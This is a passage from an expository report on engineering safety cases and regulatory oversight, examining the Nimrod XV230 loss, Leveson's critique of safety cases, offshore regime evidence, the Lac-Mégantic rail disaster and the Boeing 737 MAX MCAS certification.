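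Drawing the argument as a diagram makes such a gap easier to find, because a reader can point at one arrow and ask why it holds. Finding the gap in this example still took someone who knew what flowed through the pipes.

A system that learns from data adds a further difficulty. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional cases rely on components whose behaviour engineers understand and on a configuration that stays fixed after approval. The owner of an AI system may not control updates to its model. If a supplier's software replaced the gas detectors' simple threshold, 500 tests would support G3 only for the version tested. Lee and colleagues use a related notation, claims-arguments-evidence, in which the safety case's author writes out the reasoning that links each piece of evidence to its claim.

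### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The fire started when escaped fuel touched a very hot air duct. The crew were highly trained but could do nothing. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the fire was in a part of the aircraft that they could not reach and that had no fire protection.

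The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009. Much of it concerns a safety case that should have caught the danger. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, drew up the case with its customer, the Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

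BAE Systems was supposed to list the hazards, assess each one and say what would control it. When it handed the work over in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, a fire involving the hot duct, was both open and unclassified, so the two groups overlap. Haddon-Cave found that, at the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly.

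Either the project team or QinetiQ could have discovered otherwise by reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that the project team had not read them carefully and that QinetiQ had not read them at all, yet both signed the work off. The project team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable". In November 2004, between the handover and the completion of the case, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's judgement that the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

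Haddon-Cave attributed the carelessness to an assumption, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

A long accident-free record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. If a fleet's true rate were one fatal fire per 100,000 hours, it would be expected to have three in 300,000 hours, and the chance of having none would be about 5%. A clean record over 300,000 hours is therefore decent evidence that the risk is lower than that, but it cannot show that the risk is as low as one per million hours. If the danger arises only during and just after mid-air refuelling, and this makes up 2% of flying, the relevant experience is 6,000 hours. That supports only a claim that fires are rarer than about one per 2,000 of those hours.

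The Nimrod's record had this problem because its early years of safe flying came from an aircraft with fewer ways to catch fire. The RAF added more hot ducting around 1979 and permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling around 1989. In a speech to an oil industry conference, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, Haddon-Cave also said that the RAF had been using an ageing fleet more heavily since the late 1990s. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, and people had come to regard them as normal. The record contained these warnings, but those who cited it as proof of safety were counting only the crashes.

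Unlike the offshore regime, the Nimrod arrangement did not require anyone to convince an outside regulator before the aircraft could fly. The Ministry of Defence operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and accepted it. QinetiQ was external to both BAE Systems and the ministry, but its independence achieved little because it neither settled what its role was nor read the reports.

The ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) in April 2010 as a separate regulator for military flying. According to a presentation by the MAA (2014), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle. One of the four it rejected was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". Haddon-Cave (2017) returned to that idea in a speech to the nuclear industry, in which he also warned against "paper safety". He proposed the new name because he thought authors should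 set out to examine the risks rather than to demonstrate safety. The current military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, keeps the old name and has a chapter on common pitfalls, with the Nimrod as its main example.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies system safety, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. They will look for evidence that it is safe and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers instead try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early enough to change the design. A safety case compiled after the design is finished comes too late for that, and the Nimrod case was compiled more than 30 years after.

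In the compressor module, for example, engineers who want support for G3 will test the detectors with methane, get an excellent result and move on. If their job were instead to find a way to blow up the module, they would ask which gases the detectors would miss.

Her preferred model is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight and able to surface, which began after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963. The programme requires objective evidence about each critical part and audits it aggressively. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. However, SUBSAFE covers a narrow set of hazards on a small number of vessels with very well-trained crews. It isn't clear how much of this success would carry over to a company with less money and more kinds of hazard.

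Defenders of safety cases mostly accept that the bias exists and try to counter it. Their oldest remedy is to give the case to a reviewer whose job is to find fault. HSE reported that by the end of March 1995 its offshore assessors had raised 13 issues that companies had to resolve before acceptance and 575 more that might have prevented it. In a sample of the issues they raised, almost 45% concerned engineering and 40% concerned hazard analysis and risk assessment. As a result, companies installed new equipment and improved the fire protection of escape routes. HSE thought the prospect of this scrutiny might matter as much as the scrutiny itself, because it gave companies a reason to be thorough beforehand.

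A second remedy is to include evidence against the claim in the case. The British military safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, calls for counter-evidence, and the GSN standard now has symbols for challenging a claim. In the compressor argument, the author would attach "condensate vapour sinks below the detectors" to G3, and G3 would not count as supported until someone had answered that challenge. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, gives authors long lists of things they may have overlooked. However, authors can record only the doubts they have thought of and are willing to write down.

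In 2011, Hawkins, Kelly, Knight and Graydon proposed separating the argument that a system is safe from a confidence argument, which explains why the evidence should be believed. For the gas detectors, the confidence argument would cover who ran the tests, whether the instruments were accurate and how closely the test releases resembled real leaks. Having to answer that last question might well prompt the writer to consider condensate leaks. Some researchers go further and express confidence as a number. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined a dozen methods for doing this in 2017 and found that they could produce implausible results, which is a reason to be wary of a safety case that claims 97% confidence. Waymo, the robotaxi company, has its own method for judging a case's credibility.

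Leveson seems right about the bias, and the "safe anyway" assumption is a very clear example of it. But the Nimrod case also failed because the people who signed it did not look at the evidence against it, even though BAE Systems' reports listed the open hazards. A better notation or a confidence argument would not have helped readers who never opened the document. Leveson's alternative would also still need a written argument. After engineers have tried hard to break a design, somebody must decide whether they tried hard enough and whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and a regulator will want the reasons in writing.

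The reviewer's incentive to reject a bad case matters more. QinetiQ had little to gain from delaying its customer's project. HSE's assessors did not work for the oil companies and could keep a platform shut.

### Evidence that safety case regimes work

Leveson also complained that most writing on safety cases explained how to prepare them or gave personal opinions, and that hardly anyone had tested whether they worked. There is still little evidence either way.

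HSE's 1995 evaluation compared the calculated risks on 13 installations before and after the improvements planned in their safety cases. Expected deaths across the 13 fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, and three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE took the risks from the companies' own safety cases, and the "after" figures assumed that the companies would complete the work and that it would succeed. Any hazard a company had overlooked was missing from both totals.

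HSE did not give the regulations all the credit, because companies had already begun to change their platforms after the disaster and other new laws also applied. Of 21 companies surveyed by Aberdeen University researchers, 9 said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other 12 said the main influence was Cullen's report. Since the regulations came from that report, the two influences are hard to separate.

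The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers. Of these, 72% said the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. Yet more than one in five believed that HSE wrote the safety cases, and almost one in four thought they were HSE's instructions to companies to make improvements. The workers' confidence is poor evidence of safety when so many of them misunderstood what a safety case was.

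The 2019 review also relied on opinion. Burger asked whether a safety case is the most effective way to manage and control major accident hazards offshore. Among those who answered, 20 of 21 people from companies and trade bodies agreed, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. Burger concluded that the regime was still fit for purpose, and the formal review recommended keeping it. The samples were small, and almost everyone in them had spent years working within the system, so few had any basis for comparing it with another.

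The one person who disagreed wrote that the entire safety management system controls the hazards, "and not just one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this comment little weight because nobody else said it. But companies also complained that safety cases kept getting longer and harder to use, which lends the comment some support. HSE could find out whether people read them by asking platform workers when they last opened their platform's safety case.

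Accident records give some support for safety cases, but disasters are rare. No British platform has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the regime came fully into force in 1995. Piper Alpha was the only one in the roughly 20 years of production up to 1988. If the rate had stayed at one per 20 years, the chance of none in the 31 years since 1995 would be about 21%, so the clean record is encouraging but far from conclusive. We also can't use it to separate the effect of safety cases from that of better equipment or the shock of 167 deaths.

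Leaks are more frequent and so more informative. Companies reported 67 releases of oil, gas and other hydrocarbons in 2025, compared with 92 in 2024, according to unofficial data in HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) that HSE had not yet validated. Most of the drop was in minor events that companies had to report only under rules derived from the EU directive, which fell from 30 to 11. Without them, the total fell from 62 in 2024 to 56 in 2025. There were no "major" releases in either year. "Significant" releases fell from 27 to 19, a change that could easily be due to chance.

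Inspectors' findings are less reassuring. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that inspectors continue to find serious failings in isolation, which means closing off a pipe or pump before opening it and making sure no fuel can reach the opening. It names isolation failures as one of the main causes of hydrocarbon releases. Starting a pump with a missing valve on Piper Alpha was a similar failure. Astutis, a training company, reports from HSE's statistics that in 2024, a year with no deaths, inspectors gave a rating of poor or worse to 30% of the topics they assessed. Inspectors may concentrate on places where they expect trouble, so this is not an estimate for the whole industry, but it suggests that installations with accepted safety cases can still be badly maintained.

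A stronger test seems possible, because HSE graded the issues it raised on each safety case by severity when the regime began, and companies report leaks for each installation. A researcher with both sets of records could check whether platforms whose cases drew serious criticism later leaked more than others of the same age and type. If they did not, regulators would have reason to shift time from reviewing safety cases to inspecting platforms.

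## The Lac-Mégantic derailment and the railway's own safety management system

From March 2001, Canada required every federally regulated railway to have a safety management system (SMS). Transport Canada, the government department that regulates railways, did not approve these systems, and its policy was not to prosecute a railway for running one badly. In serious cases, the minister could order a company to correct its system. By contrast, a British offshore company commits a crime if it breaks the procedures in its accepted safety case.

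The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), a company with about 170 employees, had a safety management system (SMS) when one of its oil trains ran away and killed 47 people in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. The main account is *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

### The night of 5 July 2013

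The train left Farnham, Quebec, in the early afternoon with five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The engineer, who ran it alone, reported on departure that the lead locomotive's engine was surging. Another engineer had reported the same fault the day before, but MMA had kept the locomotive in service. The company's repair shop had earlier patched the engine with a cheap material that was too weak for the job.

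At about 22:50 the engineer stopped the train at Nantes, on a slope seven miles uphill from Lac-Mégantic. Someone else would take over there in the morning. MMA regularly left trains at Nantes overnight, unattended and on the main track.

A freight train has air brakes and hand brakes. The air brakes need a running locomotive to maintain their pressure, while a hand brake stays on once somebody has tightened its wheel. Because the air eventually leaks out, the hand brakes must be able to hold the train by themselves. The engineer set seven hand brakes, on the five locomotives and the two other vehicles that were not tank cars, but one had no effect because of a worn valve.

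To test hand brakes, an engineer should release all the air brakes and see whether the train moves. The engineer of the Lac-Mégantic train released the air brakes on the cars but left the locomotives' separate air brakes on, and those were strong enough to hold the train unaided. When the train stayed still, the engineer concluded that the hand brakes had passed the test.

The lead locomotive was now smoking heavily. The engineer discussed the smoke with a traffic controller in Bangor, Maine, and they agreed to leave the locomotive running until morning. A taxi driver collecting the engineer noticed oil droplets landing on the windshield and asked whether the locomotive should be left like that. The engineer said the company knew, and went to a hotel.

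At 23:40 somebody reported a fire on the train. Firefighters cut the fuel supply to the lead locomotive, which put out the fire but stopped the only running engine. They then switched off its electrical breakers. Both steps followed the railway's instructions. MMA sent a track foreman who had no background in operating locomotives. The controller in Farnham knew that no engine was running, but assumed that the engineer had set enough hand brakes. The firefighters and the foreman left, and air began to leak from the train's air brakes.

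The TSB worked out the forces on the train:

- needed to hold the train on the slope: about 146,700 pounds
- from the hand brakes: 48,600 pounds
- from the locomotive air brakes at first: 215,500 pounds, for a total of 264,100
- from the locomotive air brakes an hour after the shutdown: 97,400 pounds, for a total of 146,000

At 00:58 the train started to roll. It reached 65 miles per hour and derailed near the centre of the town at about 01:15. About six million litres of oil spilled and caught fire, destroying 40 buildings.

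Two other safeguards could have stopped the train. On most locomotives, cutting the electrical power sets the brakes on every car, but on this one the device that does this drew its power directly from the battery, so it did not react. Two of the trailing locomotives could restart themselves when air pressure dropped, but the engineer had shut them down by hand, unaware of MMA's instruction to leave them on.

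### How MMA set and checked its own practice

Canada's railway association drafted the national operating rules, and the minister approved them. The rules required a "sufficient" number of hand brakes and left each railway to set its own minimum. MMA's minimum for a train of this length was nine, and the engineer set seven. The TSB concluded that the train needed 15 to 20, depending on how tightly the engineer applied them, so nine would not have held it either. MMA's chart based the minimum on the number of cars and ignored the slope, although it included a note for crews to set more if conditions required it. Canadian National, a much larger railway, had separate instructions for mountain territory. On a slope like the one at Nantes, they would have required hand brakes on 40% of the train, or about 29.

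Safety therefore depended on the brake test, and MMA hardly ever checked whether crews did it properly. Its supervisors observed employees unannounced and recorded a pass or a failure. From 2009 to 2012 they recorded 3,789 checks and only 128 failures, but just 66 of those checks concerned hand brakes, and in most of these the supervisor only counted the brakes. In 2012 supervisors in the United States twice checked the brake test itself, and both employees failed. In Canada nobody had checked it since 2009.

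The engineer had passed 94 of 97 checks, none of them at Nantes and only eight outside 08:00 to 18:00. The locomotive's event recorder would have shown whether an engineer had released the right brakes, but MMA looked at the recordings only after accidents. MMA's written exams repeated a question about the minimum number of hand brakes but had no question on how to test them. In 2013 the engineer received a new certificate in March, before taking the exam at home in April.

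MMA wrote its SMS manual in 2002 but did not start implementing the system until 2010. Some parts worked to a degree. Safety committees met, managers kept databases of injuries and derailments, and the company disciplined people who broke rules. Nobody used its telephone line for reporting safety concerns. The manual listed "unintended movements" as a risk, with supervisors' checks and training among the controls. The company had therefore identified the right hazard but relied on controls that didn't work. An internal audit should have compared the manual with what crews did at Nantes, but MMA never carried one out.

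MMA also failed to assess the risks of major changes. It began running whole trains of oil in June 2012, and it handled 280% more carloads of dangerous goods in Canada in 2012 than in 2011. The extra traffic made overnight parking at Nantes routine rather than occasional. MMA did no formal risk assessment of the parking because it already had rules for securing trains. It treated the existence of those rules as evidence that crews followed them and that they were adequate.

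MMA applied the same reasoning when it moved to one-person crews. Another Canadian railway, the Quebec North Shore and Labrador, tried them in 1996 and had a collision on the second day. It resumed in 1997 under 69 conditions, including at least 120 hours of training for engineers. Transport Canada recommended this approach as a model, but MMA considered the conditions unattainable, and after a rule change in 2008 it no longer needed an exemption. MMA's risk assessment for extending one-person trains to Farnham identified 16 risks but left out the risk of one person securing a train alone at the end of a shift, again because rules for securing trains existed. MMA planned about four hours of training, but several engineers, including the one at Nantes, got only a short briefing in a manager's office.

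### What Transport Canada audited and followed up

| Date | What Transport Canada did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002 to January 2003 | Reviewed MMA's documents and visited its Farnham office. Found several procedures incomplete, including the one for internal audits. | MMA sent a revised manual in September 2003. Transport Canada did not audit the SMS again for seven years. |
| March 2010 | Audited the system in use and found that MMA had not implemented it. | MMA promised to implement it by October 2010 and to audit itself by August 2011. Nobody checked. |
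| October 2012 | Audited accident reporting and record-keeping, after learning from the media that an MMA train had blocked a crossing. | MMA sent another plan in January 2013. The auditors had not revisited the 2010 findings. |

The 2010 auditors went beyond the documents and interviewed 14 employees and managers, none of whom had seen the SMS manual. They also found that MMA had never translated it into French for its staff in Quebec. MMA explained that it had been waiting since 2003 for Transport Canada to approve the manual, but Transport Canada replied that it did not approve SMS manuals.

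The audit found the main problem three years before the accident, but the follow-up failed. Under Transport Canada's procedure, auditors closed a finding once the company had sent an acceptable plan to correct it. A company found to have a manual but no working system could therefore answer the finding by sending another document. Auditors in October 2012 could have asked to see the internal audit, which was by then 14 months overdue, but the regional director had not included it in their scope.

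Transport Canada's inspectors, who examine tracks, trains and crews directly, had also found problems with how MMA secured its trains. They recorded badly secured cars at Nantes as early as 2005. In October 2011 they found 26 cars without proper hand brakes in the Sherbrooke yard, and in May 2012 they found that a crew had left equipment without doing the brake test. MMA usually corrected each fault, but similar ones turned up later. The department's Quebec office also had doubts about MMA's plans for one-person crews, but it never verified that the company took the precautions it had promised.

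### Why a system on paper can pass

When the law requires a company to have a safety management system, a manual is the easiest evidence for the company to produce and for an auditor to check. Finding out whether employees follow the manual takes much more work. At MMA, an auditor would have had to stand beside the track at Nantes late in the evening or go through event recordings. An auditor with limited time will tend to check the manual, so a company can improve its audit results by writing better procedures even if its crews set no more hand brakes than before. A government review panel had already written in 2007 that Transport Canada seemed to consider a railway compliant if it could show that the required processes existed.

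Weak enforcement made this worse. Transport Canada's Ontario office spent five years trying to make another company, Rail America, follow its own SMS. It gave up in 2012 after concluding that it could require a railway to develop adequate procedures but not to follow them. Inspectors in Quebec saw little point in auditing an SMS if they could do nothing about the results. But the rules did allow better oversight than MMA received. In the Atlantic region, Transport Canada audited New Brunswick Southern Railway seven times between 2004 and 2013, and its auditors returned to check whether the company had carried out its plans.

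Canada still had reason to rely on more than inspection. Inspectors are good at finding broken rules, but a company with a working SMS should also find hazards that no rule covers. No regulation prohibited a railway from leaving an oil train unattended on a sloping main track, so inspectors did not question it. No rule required a physical barrier either, such as a portable derail, a device of about 40 pounds that forces a runaway train off the rails before it can pick up speed. The siding next to the train had a permanent derail. A serious risk assessment of parking at Nantes would probably have raised the question of what would hold the train if the engine stopped.

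The TSB therefore treats inspections and SMS audits as complementary. Inspections show what is wrong, audits help explain why, and the results of each should guide the other. The TSB also states that an SMS combined with inspection and enforcement reduces accident rates more effectively, but it gives no figures. Transport Canada had both inspection and audit findings on MMA but did not combine them.

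### Oversight since the accident

Canada's Auditor General reported in November 2013 that Transport Canada had done only 26% of the railway audits needed to meet its three-year target. Afterwards, according to the TSB, the department developed follow-up procedures and planned to audit every railway's SMS on a five-year cycle. It also proposed fines of up to $250,000 for companies that broke the SMS regulations.

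The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up Audit on Rail Safety* (2021) found that Transport Canada was planning its inspections better and following up on the faults they revealed. But the department had not measured whether railways' safety management systems (SMS) were effective, although reports had been urging it to do so for 14 years. It could not show that its oversight had made railways safer, and it had not used the results of its SMS audits to plan its other oversight.

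This shows only that after eight years the department could not tell whether its oversight was useful. It could have tracked, for example, how often a railway repeated the same violations, as MMA did.

The government accepted all six of the Auditor General's recommendations. Transport Canada made electronic audit files mandatory and began building a database of SMS audit findings, which should make it harder for auditors to overlook earlier ones. The minister also promised consultations on strengthening SMS, and Transport Canada committed to looking for better ways to measure its own effectiveness.

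In July, Transport Canada (2026) announced new training rules for the people who run trains. The rules will take effect in 2028 and replace regulations from 1987. They add traffic controllers to the list of safety-critical positions and require railways to record each person's training and exams. Workers must also learn crew resource management, which means using all the available people and information to operate safely. Direct inspection also remains important. After a train derailed at Repentigny, Quebec, on 5 July 2026, inspectors went to the site to check compliance with safety rules and a temporary speed limit of about 10 miles per hour, and Transport Canada (2026) stressed that it could stop operations at any time.

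### The engineer

The engineer at Nantes had been qualified since 1986 and had made about 60 eastbound trips on this service in the previous year, about 20 of them alone. Some other MMA engineers also left the locomotive brakes on during the hand brake test. Their method had never failed at Nantes because a locomotive had always been running, so they had no reason from experience to doubt it. The engineer held a valid certificate, but MMA had never examined him on the hand brake test, the skill that mattered most that night. He reported the surging engine and the smoke, as a trained operator should, but nobody dealt with the locomotive.

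The TSB could not conclude that the one-person crew contributed to the derailment. One person could have set enough hand brakes, since in a trial it took a little over 17 minutes to shut down four locomotives and apply 18 brakes. MMA's two-person crews met the company's minimum number of brakes more consistently, but that minimum would not have held this train, and a conductor used to the same practice might have accepted the same faulty test.

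A second crew member might have made more difference to the decision to leave the smoking engine running. MMA's safety rule required shutting down an engine that was smoking abnormally. The controller in Bangor could not see the locomotive and had only the engineer's account, which suggested the problem would settle. The taxi driver could see it and questioned the decision, but had no railway training to back up the objection. In December 2013 Transport Canada approved a rule requiring at least two crew members on any freight train carrying a loaded tank car of dangerous goods.

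## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification delegated to the manufacturer

Transport Canada had at least found the main fault at MMA, but the FAA's specialists never properly examined the system that went wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX, partly because Boeing's own employees did much of the checking for them. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

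### How one sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier versions of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that the new engines and their casings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Boeing countered the tendency partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to bring the nose down.

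MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It activated when an angle-of-attack sensor gave a reading above a threshold, and it moved the stabiliser back once the reading fell. Pilots could interrupt or reverse it with trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading was still high five seconds after they let go of the switches, MCAS activated again.

With a broken sensor the reading might never fall, so the cycle could go on for as long as the flight did. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, while the pilots' switches moved it at only 0.2. If one activation could move it 2.5 degrees, then:

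- a full activation takes about 9 seconds
- undoing it takes 12.5 seconds on the switches
- a pilot who trims for only 6 seconds recovers 1.2 degrees and is left 1.3 degrees nose-down

After two such rounds, the stabiliser is 2.6 degrees out of position, and the pilot has to pull hard on the control column to stay level.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), this violated both long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement. The FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft (2021) lists the single sensor and MCAS's repeated activations as the first two safety issues. The new MCAS compares readings from both sensors and activates only once each time the angle becomes too high.

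### The hazard rating

Boeing had to rate how serious it would be if MCAS activated by mistake. The scale ran from minor through major and hazardous to catastrophic, and the rating determined how reliable the equipment had to be. For normal flight Boeing chose "major", meaning the failure could reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or add to their workload. A catastrophic rating would have prevented MCAS from relying on one sensor, because FAA guidance does not allow a single failure to have catastrophic results.

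For less common flight conditions, Boeing rated the same failure "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be flying in those conditions, so the system itself was allowed a failure probability of up to 1 in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes this as a non-standard use of guidance meant for choosing flight tests. The FAA commissioned the review from a team drawn from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

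The "major" rating depended on the pilots. Boeing expected them to notice the trim wheel turning, the column getting heavier or the nose dropping, and to correct the movement at once. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure, which involves cutting power to the stabiliser motor with two switches and then trimming by hand with a wheel.

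Boeing allowed one second for the pilot to recognise the fault and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily overcome.

These times came from FAA guidance for test flights. A test pilot knows which failure is coming, so under the guidance the pilot waits three seconds before responding, to allow for an ordinary crew's slower reaction. Manufacturers then used this wait to predict how fast ordinary crews would respond. The joint review team could find no studies to support that prediction. The three-second figure dates back decades, to when crews watched their autopilots constantly, and a manufacturer had to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than one second. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the event.

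Boeing had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement and left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. On a real flight, the faulty sensor would also set off a stall warning and make the captain's speed and altitude displays disagree with the first officer's. An airline crew would therefore have to deal with several confusing problems at once, rather than the single clear problem the test pilots faced.

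### How MCAS grew and what the FAA saw

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016, after flight tests showed that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall, Boeing extended the function to low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The Seattle Times reported in March 2019 that the maximum movement rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

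Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the expanded MCAS in a simulator and that the hazard rating had not changed. The written safety assessment covered only revision C of the software requirements. Revision D extended MCAS to low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. Boeing saw no need to update the assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. It also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each.

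In June 2016, some Boeing engineers asked how erroneous sensor data would affect MCAS and whether pilots would struggle with repeated activation, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff. Their colleagues did not adequately address these concerns.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but separate groups received only fragments of information about it. The certification documents did not make clear which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser, and Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The joint review team thought that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a separate analysis if they had known the details,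 because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

Boeing also kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual. DeFazio and Larsen, the Democrats who led the House investigation, wrote to colleagues that Boeing had asked the FAA at least twice to agree to the omission, saying MCAS operated only "way outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA board that decides what training pilots need was therefore not fully aware of MCAS. Boeing had a commercial interest in the board's decision, because it had been marketing the MAX since 2014 as an aircraft that needed no simulator training.

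### What the crews faced

The same Lion Air aircraft had nearly the same failure on its previous flight. A third pilot, in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out what was happening, and the crew cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain reported the speed and altitude alerts in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser problem or that the crew had cut its power. The next crew took off the following day without knowing about either.

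| | What Boeing assumed | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of trouble | Trim wheel turning, heavy column, nose dropping | Also a false stall warning and conflicting speeds and altitudes | The same, plus a general caution alert |
| First activation | Correct response within 4 seconds | Ran for 10 seconds before the crew trimmed back | Ran for 9 seconds, and the captain corrected only part of it |
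| Repeated activation | Full correction every time | More than 20 activations, the last few not fully corrected | Aircraft still out of trim after the second |
| Stabiliser power | Crew cuts it, then trims by hand | Crew left it on | Crew cut it, then apparently restored it |

The Ethiopian crew had an advantage over the Lion Air crew because, after the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive telling MAX pilots to cut power to the stabiliser and leave it off. The crew did cut the power, but before they had fully corrected the trim. After that they could move the stabiliser only with the hand wheel, which gets harder to turn as the aircraft goes faster and further out of trim. About 32 seconds before impact they seem to have switched the power back on, trimmed briefly upwards and let go. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the last time.

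Early criticism focused on the pilots and their airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had only 207 hours on the 737. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours on the type, so they were not unusual among the pilots Boeing had designed the aircraft for. A more skilled crew might have survived, as the earlier Lion Air crew did, but the safety assessment had to hold for any qualified crew.

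### The pilot as an untested barrier

Boeing's assessment relied on pilots as heavily as a safety case might rely on a gas detector. An engineer who claims that a detector will catch 99 leaks in 100 has to produce test results, but Boeing did not test ordinary crews who were taken by surprise with every alert going off. It did have one warning. The House Transportation Committee describes a simulator scenario in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took about ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic".

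Better tests would have helped, but no practical number of simulator sessions could have justified leaving so much to the pilots. Suppose Boeing had put 60 airline crews through the full failure without telling them what to expect, and all 60 had coped. That would show with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1 crew in 20 would fail. But if a sensor failed in this way once in 100,000 flights, and 1 crew in 20 lost control, the aircraft would crash from this cause once in 2 million flights. The joint review puts the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash from any cause in 2.5 to 3 million flights. Boeing therefore needed to make the failure less likely or less dangerous, which its own design instructions required it to try before relying on pilots.

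The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could set off, and that the FAA develop validated ways of testing how crews respond. It did not propose that manufacturers stop counting on pilots. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said in an NTSB press release that there was a gap between the assumptions and what the crews had experienced.

Developers can still make this kind of mistake when a system has no pilot. A robotaxi company might assume that a remote assistant will understand a blocked junction within ten seconds, or that a passenger will know when it is safe to get out. The safety case should also cover these assumptions and support them with evidence from tests in realistic conditions.

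### How the FAA delegates to Boeing

American law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified private people. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, it authorises a unit within a company to do this work. The company submits plans stating which rules apply to a new aircraft and how it will show compliance. The FAA then decides which compliance findings to make itself. For the rest, members of the unit examine their colleagues' evidence and sign on the FAA's behalf, while the FAA supervises and audits the unit. In the terms used for assessors, the unit can be independent of the design team, but it is not external.

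When the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined the arrangement in 2019, Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The office had only two technical staff for each Boeing programme, and some were new and had little experience. The FAA initially let the ODA accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. It delegated more as the project went on, including safety documents covering MCAS that it had first kept for itself.

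Unit members also had trouble reaching the FAA. Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle a problem inside the unit first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify an existing FAA method, and they then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation. An engineer with a vague worry about a new system had no easy way to raise it with the FAA.

### The undue-pressure survey

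FAA policy requires companies to protect employees in their Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) from undue pressure. In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its ODA members about such pressure. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress. Boeing's slides, titled "Undue Pressure: Key Learnings and Next Steps", appear in the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of an October 2019 hearing.

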